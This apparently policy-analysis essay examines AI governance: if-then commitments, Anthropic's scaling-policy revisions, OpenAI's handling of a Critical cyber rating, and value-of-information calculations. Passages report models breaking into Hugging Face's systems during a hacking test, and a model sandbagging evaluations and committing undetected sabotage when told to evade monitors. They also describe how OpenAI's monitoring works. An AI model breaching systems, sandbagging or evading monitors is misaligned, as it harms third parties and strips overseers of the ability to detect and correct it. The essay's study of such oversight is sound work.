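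Mengesha blames incentives for the gap. A company that keeps emergency capacity in reserve pays for it alone, while everyone shares the benefit. A vague plan also leaves a company more room to bargain with regulators and competitors. Other fields have found partial solutions. The International Health Regulations require countries to report outbreaks by a deadline, and the International Atomic Energy Agency has a standard scale for nuclear accidents, so officials don't have to argue about definitions during one. But these arrangements took decades to develop, and there may not be that much time for AI.

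Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry. An independent panel would write a set of scenarios, and AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan for them. Each plan would state what would make the organisation act, what it would then do and what resources it had set aside. The public authority in charge would compare the plans for gaps, such as two organisations that each expect the other to move first. A company with a good plan might get access to public computing resources or government contracts. A company might also post a bond and lose it if it failed to act when the conditions in its plan were met.

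The best reply to this argument is that the registry is itself an information-generating policy. It collects information about what people intend to do instead of about AI, and Mengesha thinks this kind of transparency might greatly improve coordination even without legal commitments. Barrett and Dannenberg's results are a reason to be sceptical. Their players could also see everyone's pledges, and most broke their own when the threshold was very uncertain. An emergency plan may be easier to keep, since a company in a crisis often has its own reasons to act. Still, Mengesha describes a minimum version of the registry without bonds, and the bonds look more important than that suggests. Mengesha acknowledges that organisations might file impressive plans they have no ability or intention to carry out, and that having the plans on file might make everyone too confident.

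### Acting without knowing which scenario holds

In *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, Lempert (2025) makes the most fundamental criticism, which questions the aim of finding out which future is coming. Lempert argues that seeking better predictions can be counterproductive and sometimes dangerous, and that people facing a problem such as climate change should manage uncertainty through the actions they choose rather than rely on science to remove it first. Lempert's example is a mix of carbon taxes and technology subsidies designed to reduce emissions across many possible futures, which a government can adopt without settling which forecast is right.

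Mengesha applies the same criticism to AI, warning that planning around a forecast can end in deadlock or overconfidence. The strong claim for information-generating policies is open to both problems, because under it governments would identify the scenario before choosing a policy. Deadlock is especially likely with AI because people who expect fast progress and people who expect a plateau can easily explain away the same test result.

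A defender of information policy can reply that Lempert's own method uses monitoring, as in the Californian water plan. But the water agency only had to notice a shortfall, not find out which climate forecast was correct, because the same corrective action made sense whatever the cause. A government could monitor AI in this way. It might require stronger security at AI companies once models could break into well-defended networks, whether that happened in Big AI or in Takeoff.

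Lempert's argument is a serious problem for the strong claim but hardly affects the weak one. A measurement can be very useful to a government even if it reveals very little about the overall scenario, as long as it is tied to a decision.

### Adding levers or restricting AI now

Most of these critics want to keep information-generating policies and add to them. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) calls California's law a first step but criticizes it for not verifying what companies report. Stanford Law School's *California’s Disclosure Gambit* (2026) also considers the law insufficient for a technology the law itself treats as potentially catastrophic, and contrasts it with the inspections and verification of nuclear regulation. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) would have the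 agency that receives incident reports contain the incident and then strengthen defences against the next one.

A smaller group wants restrictions now and thinks information policy is a substitute that makes restrictions less likely. The clearest statement of this view is *Why AI Evaluation Regimes Are Bad*, a post by an adviser to ControlAI, a group that campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. It argues that evaluations make sense only where the law forbids dangerous systems, and that they draw money and talent away from passing such laws. The adviser knew of no case of an outside evaluation forcing a company to delay or change a model. The post's other main objection is that evaluators let companies proceed until someone shows that a particular system is dangerous, when companies should have to show that their research won't kill everyone. It adds that evaluators depend on the companies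 for access to models, which discourages public criticism.

Readers of the post objected that several such laws exist, including the EU's AI Act and SB 53, and that evaluators helped get them passed. They added that legislators are reluctant to require a test that nobody knows how to run, so someone has to develop the tests first.

Law professors Woodrow Hartzog and Neil Richards, writing with colleagues outside the debate about superintelligence, make a related charge in *Against AI Half Measures* (2025). They argue that transparency alone gives an illusion of protection while the harm continues, and that industry likes it for this reason. Hartzog (2023) had already warned the US Senate that such measures might leave the impression that lawmakers had done enough. Hartzog, Richards and their colleagues want outright bans on the most dangerous designs and uses. But they also call transparency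 necessary and support many of the disclosure bills they discuss, as long as legislators combine them with stronger duties.

People can want restrictions now and still support evaluations. In *Taking control*, Miotti and Wasil (2023) propose a worldwide cap on the computing power used to train an AI system, and they also want developers to pass safety evaluations before dangerous experiments. This puts the burden of proof on developers, as the ControlAI adviser wants, and still relies on testing.

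California's experience gives only limited support to the charge that disclosure substitutes for stronger rules. According to Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026), SB 53 contains the transparency and incident reporting that the state's politicians would accept after rejecting stronger safety requirements. Disclosure can't have crowded out a bill that had already failed. It may have reduced the pressure for another one, or it may supply the evidence that gets one passed. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* expresses hope for the second outcome, describing disclosure as infrastructure for future policy.

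The two groups of critics also disagree about how much is already known. Those who want to add levers think future findings should decide when to use them. ControlAI's *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?* argues that companies must not build superintelligence. For someone already convinced of that, hardly any test result would change the right policy. More information is then worth little to them, for the reason given in the first argument, even if governments have all the power they need.

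## Commitments that fix the response in advance

If a company or government decides in advance how it will respond to a finding, it doesn't have to look for the will, the legal power or a workable plan during an emergency. People who favour this approach take a middle position on information-generating policies. They accept that knowledge alone may change nothing, so they attach an action to each test before anyone runs it.

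In an if-then commitment, a developer promises to have certain safeguards in place if a model turns out to have a certain dangerous ability. If the safeguards aren't ready, the developer delays the model. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, explained it in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment.

### Karnofsky's example, step by step

Karnofsky works through the case of chemical and biological weapons. Few people know how to make these weapons, and hardly any of those people want to. An AI model that could replace an expert adviser would make the knowledge available to anyone who wanted to make them.

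The trigger is the ability to coach a malicious person through making and releasing a catastrophic weapon, with a substantial chance of success. Karnofsky suggests in footnotes that the person might have a college education, $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise, and that a substantial chance might mean more than 10 percent. He does not specify how much damage counts as catastrophic.

The developer then needs a way to test for this ability. The ideal experiment would ask ordinary people to build and release a weapon with the model's help, and compare them with people who had no model. Nobody can run it, but researchers can approximate it. Volunteers could do laboratory work on a harmless substitute that presents similar difficulties, although this is slow and expensive. A human expert could also play the AI in a chat channel, which would show where novices get stuck and supply material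 for automated tests. Most tests in use in 2024 were much simpler, such as questions about biology and chemistry.

A simple test can reassure but can't confirm a danger, because a model that does badly on biology questions is unlikely to be a good adviser on weapons, while one that does well might still be little use in a laboratory. Karnofsky suggests leaving a buffer by starting the response when tests show that the trigger may be close. Testers also have to try hard to get the best performance out of a model, because different prompts or extra tools may improve its results.

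If the model has the ability, the developer may offer the model only in ways that reliably prevent a determined person from getting the advice. The developer must also protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who stole them could remove the model's restrictions. A "red team" tests the restrictions on users by trying to get around them, and the developer counts them as adequate only if the team fails.

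A developer that can't meet these requirements must not release the model or even store it. Karnofsky says that in practice this probably means pausing development at the first warning signs. If the developer could continue anyway, it would have committed only to trying to meet the requirements.

### Why people who expect different futures might agree

Someone who thinks the dangerous ability is imminent expects such a commitment to produce important safeguards soon, while someone who thinks the ability is decades away expects the commitment to require little more than testing. Karnofsky thinks both could therefore support it without first settling who is right.

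The costs therefore fall mainly in the scenarios where the ability appears. In Plateau, a company might only have to pay for some tests, while in Takeoff it might have to stop its most valuable project. As with the Californian water plan, the response depends on a measurement, so nobody has to work out which scenario holds. This makes if-then commitments a promising kind of scenario-robust policy.

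Committing early also gives a developer time to prepare. If it expects a model to reach the trigger in two years, it can hire security staff now. But a promise to pause is easiest to make when no product is waiting for release, so an early promise is weak evidence that the developer will keep it.

Karnofsky acknowledges several limits. Testers can probably never rule out a dangerous ability completely, so people who think the danger is huge and close may find any trigger too lax. The method suits sudden disasters better than harms that build up through many small events. It would do little about the concentration of power in Big AI, for example. He didn't expect voluntary promises to stop companies from racing towards large profits. He saw these promises as prototypes for regulation, which he thought might be possible within about two years.

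### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), sets of safeguards that became stricter as models became more capable. Anthropic described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left the higher levels largely undefined, hoping to fill them in once it knew more. If it couldn't put the required safeguards in place in time, it would pause development and release.

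*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's analysis for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), explains that Anthropic's promise always had an exception. In 2023, a footnote let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless competitor heading for global catastrophe. The second version, in October 2024, widened the exception to cover any competitor about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

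The policy did affect what Anthropic built. To meet the ASL-3 standard, the company developed classifiers, AI filters that block dangerous requests and answers, and it began using ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. Anthropic (2026) says that the policy made safeguards a requirement for launching models and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. Anthropic's commitment was probably part of the reason the other companies made theirs.

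Applying the triggers was harder. By early 2026, Anthropic's models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low. But the tests weren't good enough to show that the risk was high, which is the weakness of simple tests in Karnofsky's example. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. The company used the stricter safeguards as a precaution, but found that its uncertainty was a weak argument for asking other companies and governments to act.

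A similar problem arose with automated research. One threshold was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote researcher at Anthropic. If a model crossed it, the company would have to make a positive case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective. It published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway. Two weeks later, it replaced the policy with one that did not include the threshold.

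### What version 3.0 changed

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, released on 24 February 2026, dropped the pause commitment. The policy now separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic still promises to keep at least ASL-3 protections for models that reach its chemical and biological thresholds. It now only recommends that the industry adopt security strong enough to stop a foreign state from stealing a model's weights. The threshold for automated research is now a model that can compress two years of AI progress into one.

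Anthropic replaced the pause with two kinds of disclosure. Every three to six months, it publishes a Risk Report that covers its models' abilities, the safeguards and the overall risk, and explains why the company decided to proceed. It also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of safety goals it intends to meet but doesn't treat as binding.

Anthropic gives three main reasons for the change. First, the test results were too unclear to persuade anyone else. Second, the US government had turned towards competitiveness and growth, and federal discussion of AI safety had made little progress. Third, the higher safety levels might be impossible for one company to reach. RAND, for instance, considered its top security standard currently unachievable and thought meeting it would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic says it could have defined the higher levels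 to be easy to meet, but that this would have defeated their purpose.

Williams and Freund report two further arguments from Anthropic. The first is that if it paused alone, less careful developers might take the lead, and it would lose its ability to do safety research. The second is that the old policy gave it a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because the required response would be so burdensome. A burdensome response can therefore make the information that triggers it less reliable, which is a serious problem for a policy that relies on both.

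They first reacted negatively to the new policy but came to view it more favourably as they studied it. They had never thought a pause likely, and they prefer an honest account of what the company will do to a promise it would break or use the exception to avoid. They also value the Risk Reports because these cover some models that the company uses only internally. They worry most that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would have shown that the company considered the danger serious, and might have prompted others to act. A report in which the company called the risk unacceptable but defended the release would probably attract much less attention.

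Critics see the change as evidence that Anthropic's promises are unreliable. Williams and Freund say that many people had understood the pause commitment as binding, that Anthropic had not corrected them, and that some now trust its new commitments less. Some critics also say the original promise was stronger than the company now suggests. Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, agrees that its biggest change was moving away from the implied promise to pause.

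Anthropic's reasons are plausible, but competition, slow governments and uncertain tests were all foreseeable in 2023. A promise to pause is useful because it holds even when pausing would hurt the company. Version 3.0 replaced part of an if-then commitment with more information, which brings back the problem the commitment was supposed to solve.

None of the next three versions restored the pause commitment. Version 3.1, in April 2026, clarified the threshold for automated research and stated that Anthropic remains free to pause whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate. Version 3.2, later that month, let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose Anthropic's board, request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. Version 3.3, in May, revised the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons.

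### OpenAI's framework meets GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's promises have had a more direct test, because the company announced that a model had reached its highest threshold. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets a High and a Critical threshold for biological and chemical abilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general instruction.

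A High rating requires safeguards before release, and a Critical rating requires them during development too. If a model was rated Critical, OpenAI promised to halt further development until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. It expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level.

Outsiders tended to see Critical, the top level in OpenAI's framework, as a firm limit. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a review on the forum LessWrong, took it to mean that OpenAI shouldn't train the model further and might even have to delete it. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) described it as the level at which models are unsafe to release publicly. But the 2025 framework permits release if OpenAI's safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

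The events of summer 2026 began with an accident. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of hacking ability called ExploitGym. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it a "significant security incident" (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). Astra, the model that OpenAI would soon rate as Critical, was not involved. OpenAI later concluded that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the break-in.

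OpenAI immediately stopped research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet, then let the runs resume one by one under tighter controls. It also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release.

On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra, a conclusion it had reached the night before. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements, strengthened protection of the weights and began monitoring all uses of Astra as an agent. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that development would slow until the right safeguards were ready, as the framework required.

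In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, OpenAI disclosed the two-week pause and said that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. It also described a new monitoring system in which detectors check the model's internal activity and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. If the investigators find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the work it monitors. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August.

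OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, confirmed the Critical rating. In tests led by experts, Astra took control of a computer through a well-protected browser when the browser opened a single file, and gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account. The post also concluded that the safeguards were good enough for release. Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in tests that tried to trick it into helping with forbidden hacking, compared with 59 percent for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a test based on the Hugging Face break-in, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems 56 percent of the time and Astra never did. OpenAI released Astra two days after the post, initially limiting its most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers.

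The table compares the April 2025 framework with what OpenAI reported doing.

| What the framework called for | What OpenAI did |
| --- | --- |
| Extra safeguards during development once a model reaches Critical, or OpenAI forecasts that it will | Introduced them from 7 August, before the formal rating |
| A halt to further development until OpenAI specifies safeguards that meet a Critical standard | Paused work that didn't meet the new security rules, but continued some training of Astra under tighter controls |
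| An updated framework before any model reaches Critical (an expectation, not a firm promise) | Was still promising a revision on 18 August |
| Safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk before release | Judged on 1 September that it had them, and released Astra on 3 September |
| Publication of test results and the reasons for release | Published them, including some unfavourable findings |

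The halt is the most doubtful item. OpenAI can argue that the requirement applied only once Astra had definitely reached Critical, and that OpenAI had described the necessary safeguards by then. But it described them in the same post where it announced that they were sufficient, and the framework link in its *Path to Astra* still led to the 2025 version, so outsiders had no earlier Critical standard to check the decision against.

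Under the framework, if OpenAI finds that a highly capable model can undermine its safeguards, the case for those safeguards has to hold up despite that ability. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes carried out sabotage undetected. OpenAI answered that these results came largely from tests that instructed the model to misbehave, and that Astra was otherwise less likely to break security rules. That may be a good reason to release the model, but it relies on Astra behaving well rather than on monitors catching it when it doesn't.

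The case still supports the middle position to some extent. An evaluation led to restrictions within a day, and OpenAI delayed parts of a valuable product's development and release. The ControlAI adviser complained that no outside evaluation had forced a company to delay a model, but that doesn't cover this case because OpenAI ran the evaluation itself. However, OpenAI says the two-week pause followed the Hugging Face break-in, and the framework had no trigger for that kind of incident. OpenAI was also willing to delay later models. In late September, *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries* (Hale, 2026) reported that the company had pulled the release of GPT-6.1.

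### What would people have promised in 2020?

Companies can weaken their commitments gradually, and each step may look reasonable to people who have got used to the latest models. Michael Dickens has proposed a "retroactive" test that avoids this. The test is to work out what triggers people would have committed to in 2020, and then check whether AI has met them since.

In 2020, an AI that finds unknown flaws in well-protected systems and writes working attacks by itself would have been a natural example of a development that should make companies stop and reconsider. So would an AI that breaks into another company's computers during a test. Both had happened by September 2026. Anyone who would have said in 2020 that these events called for a pause, but now thinks one is unnecessary, should be able to say what they have learned since then that justifies the change.

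Sometimes they will have a good answer. People in 2020 might also have chosen fluent conversation or success in professional exams as a trigger, and a pause over either would now look like a mistake. The test is open to hindsight, because people can choose the 2020 triggers already knowing what AI can do, so someone who already wants a pause can easily think of triggers that AI has met.

Actual written commitments are better evidence than hypothetical ones. Under OpenAI's 2023 framework, as Karnofsky quotes it, the company could release only models that scored "medium" or below after safeguards, and could continue developing only those that scored "high" or below. Astra's safeguards would have had to lower its cyber risk by two levels before release. The 2025 version dropped the medium level and required only that the safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk. Astra might have met the older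 standard, but OpenAI no longer had to show that it did.

### Making the commitments harder to escape

Vague triggers caused trouble at both companies, and both sensibly responded by acting once they could no longer rule out a danger. An if-then commitment could require this by making the developer show that a model is below the threshold. This would cause more false alarms, and in the Plateau scenario a company might pay for safeguards it never needs.

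The promised response can be just as vague. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, another LessWrong post, objects that "sufficiently minimizing" a risk sounds right for any dangerous ability, so it specifies almost nothing about what a particular one requires. A developer could instead publish a measurable standard before it trains the model. For example, it could name an outside red team and promise not to release the model until that team had failed to get around the safeguards within a set time.

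Someone other than the developer could also decide whether a model has met a trigger, which would reduce the incentive to avoid an answer that requires an expensive response. OpenAI took a step in this direction in November 2026, when it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would examine its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring from inside the company. Such assessments would reduce the incentive most if the assessors' findings could trigger the response without the company's agreement.

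Preventing a company from rewriting its promises is harder, because some revision is necessary. Karnofsky expected many early tests and safeguards to look ill-conceived within a year or two, and Anthropic revised its policy seven times in less than three years. Some of those changes corrected mistakes, but others made the policy less demanding at a convenient moment. In May 2025, the month it put the ASL-3 safeguards into use, Anthropic changed the security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported that OpenAI's 2025 revision stopped tracking persuasion as a catastrophic risk. OpenAI said that persuasion didn't fit its definition of severe harm and that it would handle the problem through other policies.

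A company could make a commitment easy to correct but hard to escape by letting itself strengthen the commitment at any time but requiring an independent body to approve any weakening. It could also promise never to apply a weaker rule to a model already in training. A financial bond like the one Mengesha proposes for emergency plans would add a penalty. Legal duties could bind companies more tightly, but both companies have written separate documents to show that they comply with the new laws. OpenAI (2026) says its Preparedness Framework includes practices beyond current legal requirements, and those are the promises it can most easily change.

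Even a precise and permanent promise binds only the company that makes it. Karnofsky defended escape clauses for early commitments so that a careful developer wouldn't have to fall behind a careless one. OpenAI's clause is fairly strict. The company may lower its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without them, but it must rigorously confirm that this has happened, announce the change, avoid meaningfully increasing the overall risk and remain more protective than the other developer. Anthropic's old exception could apply earlier, when a competitor was on track to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. These clauses make the commitments least reliable in Arms Race, where competitors are least likely to hold back.

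Companies could reduce the problem by promising to adopt stronger safeguards if their competitors do the same. Anthropic's new policy partly does this, since the company will consider stronger measures if others adopt them or if it has a clear lead. But if every company waits for another to act first, none will strengthen its safeguards. Karnofsky's solution was regulation, probably with international coordination, so that the same triggers would apply to everyone. Williams and Freund argue that Anthropic's own reasoning also supports regulation, because if no company can reasonably pause alone, Anthropic should be campaigning harder for rules that would make its competitors pause too.

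## How much a warning is worth, with a worked calculation

An if-then commitment makes it more likely that someone will act on a warning. How much that matters depends on what the warning is worth, which decision theory typically measures as the value of information. This is the expected improvement in outcome from deciding after a signal arrives instead of before. If the outcome is money, it is also the most anyone should pay for the signal. *The Fair Price to Pay a Spy* explains Ronald Howard's classic 1966 example, in which a construction company is about to submit a sealed bid for a government contract. A spy offers to reveal the lowest competing bid, and the company has to work out a fair price for that information.

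### Why free information can't hurt a single decision maker

Suppose a government has to choose one of several policies and can run a free test first. If it decides now, it picks the policy with the best expected result. If it waits for the test, it can pick whichever policy is best given the result, and its prospects are the average over all the results the test might give. The value of the test is the difference:

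Value of information = Σₖ P(eₖ) × maxⱼ EU(Aⱼ | eₖ) − maxⱼ EU(Aⱼ)

Here each Aⱼ is a policy, each eₖ is a possible test result, P is probability, and EU is expected utility, decision theory's term for a policy's expected result.

This difference is never negative. The government could ignore the test result and adopt the policy it would have chosen anyway, which would leave it as well off as if it had decided at once. Choosing the best policy after each result is at least as good. The difference is zero if the same policy is best whatever the result, which is the critics' point about findings that change no decision.

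The statistician I. J. Good published the best-known proof in 1967. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, describes several earlier versions, including an unpublished note by the philosopher Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Hosiasson, a Polish logician. Good acknowledged the influence of Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer, who in 1961 had analysed the value of taking a statistical sample.

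The proof needs some assumptions, which Skyrms sets out in *The Value of Knowledge*. One is that the test does not change the situation or remove any of the options. Skyrms gives the example of an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to make sure it is dry. AI testing can fail in a similar way. For example, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. Another assumption is that the decision maker will interpret the result correctly and then choose the best option. A government that learns of a danger but can't respond does not meet the second part of this assumption.

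Good's result also requires the information to be free. On a traditional view, which Wheeler describes as lore, apparent exceptions to the result involve a hidden cost of learning. A reporting system that costs more than the value of its information is not worth buying, however accurate its reports are.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are purely illustrative. A government thinks AI progress will be fast with probability 0.3 and slow with probability 0.7. It can adopt light rules or strict ones. Light rules cause no loss if progress is slow but a loss of 100 if it is fast. Strict rules cause a loss of 20 if progress is slow, because they hold back useful products, but they limit the loss to 30 if it is fast.

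With no further information, the expected losses are:

- Light rules: 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 100 = 30
- Strict rules: 0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × 30 = 23

The government should therefore choose strict rules, which have an expected loss of 23. If it could find out for certain which world it was in, it would choose light rules in the slow world and strict rules in the fast one, and its expected loss would be 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 30 = 9. Perfect information is worth 23 − 9 = 14 to this government, and no real evaluation or reporting system could be worth more.

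Now suppose the government has an imperfect signal that produces a warning in 80 percent of fast worlds and 10 percent of slow ones. It adopts strict rules after a warning and light rules otherwise.

| What happens | Probability | Rules | Loss | Probability × loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fast progress, warning | 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 | Strict | 30 | 7.2 |
| Slow progress, false alarm | 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07 | Strict | 20 | 1.4 |
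| Fast progress, no warning | 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 | Light | 100 | 6.0 |
| Slow progress, no warning | 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63 | Light | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1 | | | 14.6 |

If the probability of fast progress is p, light rules have an expected loss of 100p and strict rules have an expected loss of 20 + 10p, so strict rules are better when p is above about 0.22. After a warning, p is 0.24 / 0.31, or about 0.77. With no warning, it is 0.06 / 0.69, or about 0.09. The best choice is therefore strict rules after a warning and light rules otherwise. Using the signal this way lowers the expected loss from 23 to 14.6, so the signal is worth 8.4.

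That gain is an average over the two worlds. In the slow world, the government's expected loss falls from 20 to 2. In the fast world, it rises from 30 to 44, because one time in five no warning comes and the government adopts light rules when it needs strict ones. A government that would otherwise have chosen light rules does slightly worse in the slow world instead, because of false alarms.

This is a problem for the claim that information-generating policies are harmless in every scenario. Good's theorem guarantees only that the gains outweigh the losses on average, and calculating that average requires the kind of probabilities Narayanan and Kapoor distrust. For a government that starts with strict rules, using the signal is harmless in both worlds only if the signal never misses fast progress. The government could require stronger evidence before relaxing the rules, but then it would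 benefit less often.

### Which numbers matter most

The value of the signal depends heavily on what the government believed beforehand. If it had put the probability of fast progress below about 3 percent, it should keep light rules even after a warning. If it had put it above about 56 percent, it should keep strict rules even without one. Either way, the signal is worthless to it. The signal is worth most, about 10.9, when the probability is 22 percent and the government has no preference between light and strict rules. So people who are already confident about which future is coming can, without contradiction, place little value on a signal that undecided people would value highly.

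Missed warnings matter more than false alarms because a miss lowers the payoff by 70, from 100 to 30, while a false alarm lowers it by 20. If the signal detected only 50 percent of fast worlds, its value would fall from 8.4 to 2.1, and at 40 percent it would be zero. If instead the false alarm rate rose from 10 percent to 40 percent, the signal would still be worth 4.2.

The signal's value also depends on the loss from strict rules in the slow world. If that loss were 5 instead of 20, the government should keep strict rules whatever the signal showed. The signal is valuable here because both mistakes cause large losses.

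People who disagree about the losses may also disagree about which test is better. In 1951, the mathematician David Blackwell proved that one signal is at least as valuable as another to every decision maker only if the other is equivalent to the first with random noise added. Consider a more sensitive test that gives a warning in 95 percent of fast worlds but also in 40 percent of slow ones. Neither this test nor the original is a noisy version of the other. With the original losses, the sensitive test gives an expected loss of 15.65, slightly worse than the original test's 14.6. But if light rules in a fast world would lead to a loss of 300, the original test is useless, because even without a warning, the 9 percent chance of fast progress is too high for the government to choose light rules. The sensitive test would still cut the expected loss from 23 to 18.65.

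### Adding the lever

The calculation so far assumes that the government can adopt either set of rules as soon as the signal arrives. Suppose instead that light rules are already in force, and that an attempt to switch to strict rules after a warning succeeds with probability q.

If nothing changes, the expected loss is 30. Switching in a fast world reduces the loss by 70, and the probability that the world is fast and a warning arrives is 0.24, so switching after these warnings reduces the expected loss by 16.8. Switching after a false alarm adds 20 to the loss, and the probability of a false alarm is 0.07, so this adds 1.4 to the expected loss. The net reduction is 15.4 if the switch always succeeds. If it succeeds with probability q, the expected loss is 30 − 15.4q.

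Strict rules now would give 23. Waiting to learn is better only if 15.4q is more than 7, so q must exceed about 0.45. A government that doubts it could act on a warning should therefore adopt strict rules now, even though the signal is free and fairly accurate. This doesn't contradict Good's theorem, because the information is still worth 15.4q to a government with light rules and never does harm on average. But postponing strict rules to wait for the information can do harm.

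An if-then commitment that raised q from 0.4 to 0.7 would cut the expected loss from waiting from 23.8 to 19.2, making waiting the better choice. Better testing would help less if the lever were weak. At q = 0.5, raising the detection rate from 80 to 90 percent reduces the expected loss by about 1, while raising q to 0.6 reduces it by about 1.5. At q = 0, better testing doesn't reduce the loss at all.

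The government could also start with strict rules and relax them if no warning came. Suppose it succeeds in relaxing them with probability r. In slow worlds without a warning (probability 0.63), relaxing the rules reduces the loss by 20, which lowers the expected loss by 12.6. In fast worlds without a warning (probability 0.06), it increases the loss by 70, which raises the expected loss by 4.2. The net reduction is 8.4, so the expected loss is 23 − 8.4r.

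| Chance that the change of rules succeeds | Start light, tighten after a warning | Start strict, relax if there is no warning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 30.0 | 23.0 |
| 0.25 | 26.2 | 20.9 |
| 0.5 | 22.3 | 18.8 |
| 0.75 | 18.5 | 16.7 |
| 1 | 14.6 | 14.6 |

If tightening and relaxing are equally likely to succeed, starting strict is better unless both are certain. Starting light is better only if tightening is considerably easier than relaxing. For example, if strict rules had an even chance of being relaxed when they should be (r = 0.5), the chance of light rules being tightened when they should be (q) would have to be above 0.73. People who want to collect information before regulating and people who want restrictions now may therefore be disagreeing about q and r, which depend on how governments behave, rather than about what a warning would show.

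### A policy that needs no warning

The government could also choose a third option, a resilience policy that limits the damage from whatever happens. Its loss is 3 in the slow world and 43 in the fast one, so its expected loss is 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 43 = 15.

| Approach | Loss if slow | Loss if fast | Expected loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Light rules | 0 | 100 | 30 |
| Strict rules | 20 | 30 | 23 |
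| Follow the signal, with a lever that always works | 2 | 44 | 14.6 |
| Resilience policy | 3 | 43 | 15 |
| Perfect information, with a lever that always works | 0 | 30 | 9 |

The resilience policy performs nearly the same as the signal in each world, without revealing which world holds. Starting light and waiting for a warning beats the resilience policy only if q is above 0.97, and starting strict beats it only if r is above 0.95. A less effective resilience policy would do worse than the signal, and real ones might be better or worse than the one assumed here.

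The government could also start with the resilience policy and try to switch to strict rules after a warning, which would make its expected loss 15 − 1.9q. The warning still helps, but far less than before, because the resilience policy has already removed most of the loss from guessing wrong. A government with good defences should therefore pay less for a warning than one with none.

### Late warnings and decisions that can't be undone

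A warning may also come too late for the response to work fully. Suppose strict rules take effect so late that they prevent only half of the 70 units of damage they could have prevented. The saving in fast worlds falls from 16.8 to 8.4, and subtracting 1.4 for false alarms leaves 7. The expected loss is now 30 − 7q, so even if the lever is certain to work, waiting is no better than adopting strict rules at the start. Halving the benefit of the response weakens the case for waiting as much as a lever that fails more than half the time.

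Delay is less dangerous for a government that starts with strict rules. If reassuring evidence arrives a year late, the country loses a year of useful products, but the delay hasn't allowed a catastrophe. This argument is weaker if strict rules do a lot of harm or if nobody can relax them later.

Economists studied this kind of problem in the 1970s, when governments were deciding whether to develop wilderness. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and the economist Claude Henry, also in 1974, identified what is now called quasi-option value. A government can't get a valley back after damming it, but if it preserves the valley, it can still build the dam if it later learns that few people care about the valley. If it expects to learn more, it should count the ability to choose later as an extra benefit of preservation, even if it isn't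 averse to risk.

The OECD defines quasi-option value as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible action. It exists only when the outcome is uncertain, the action is irreversible and there is a chance to learn more before acting. For example, a government deciding whether to dam a valley learns nothing by waiting if nobody is going to study the valley. If the dam is easy to remove, the government can build it now and correct a mistake later.

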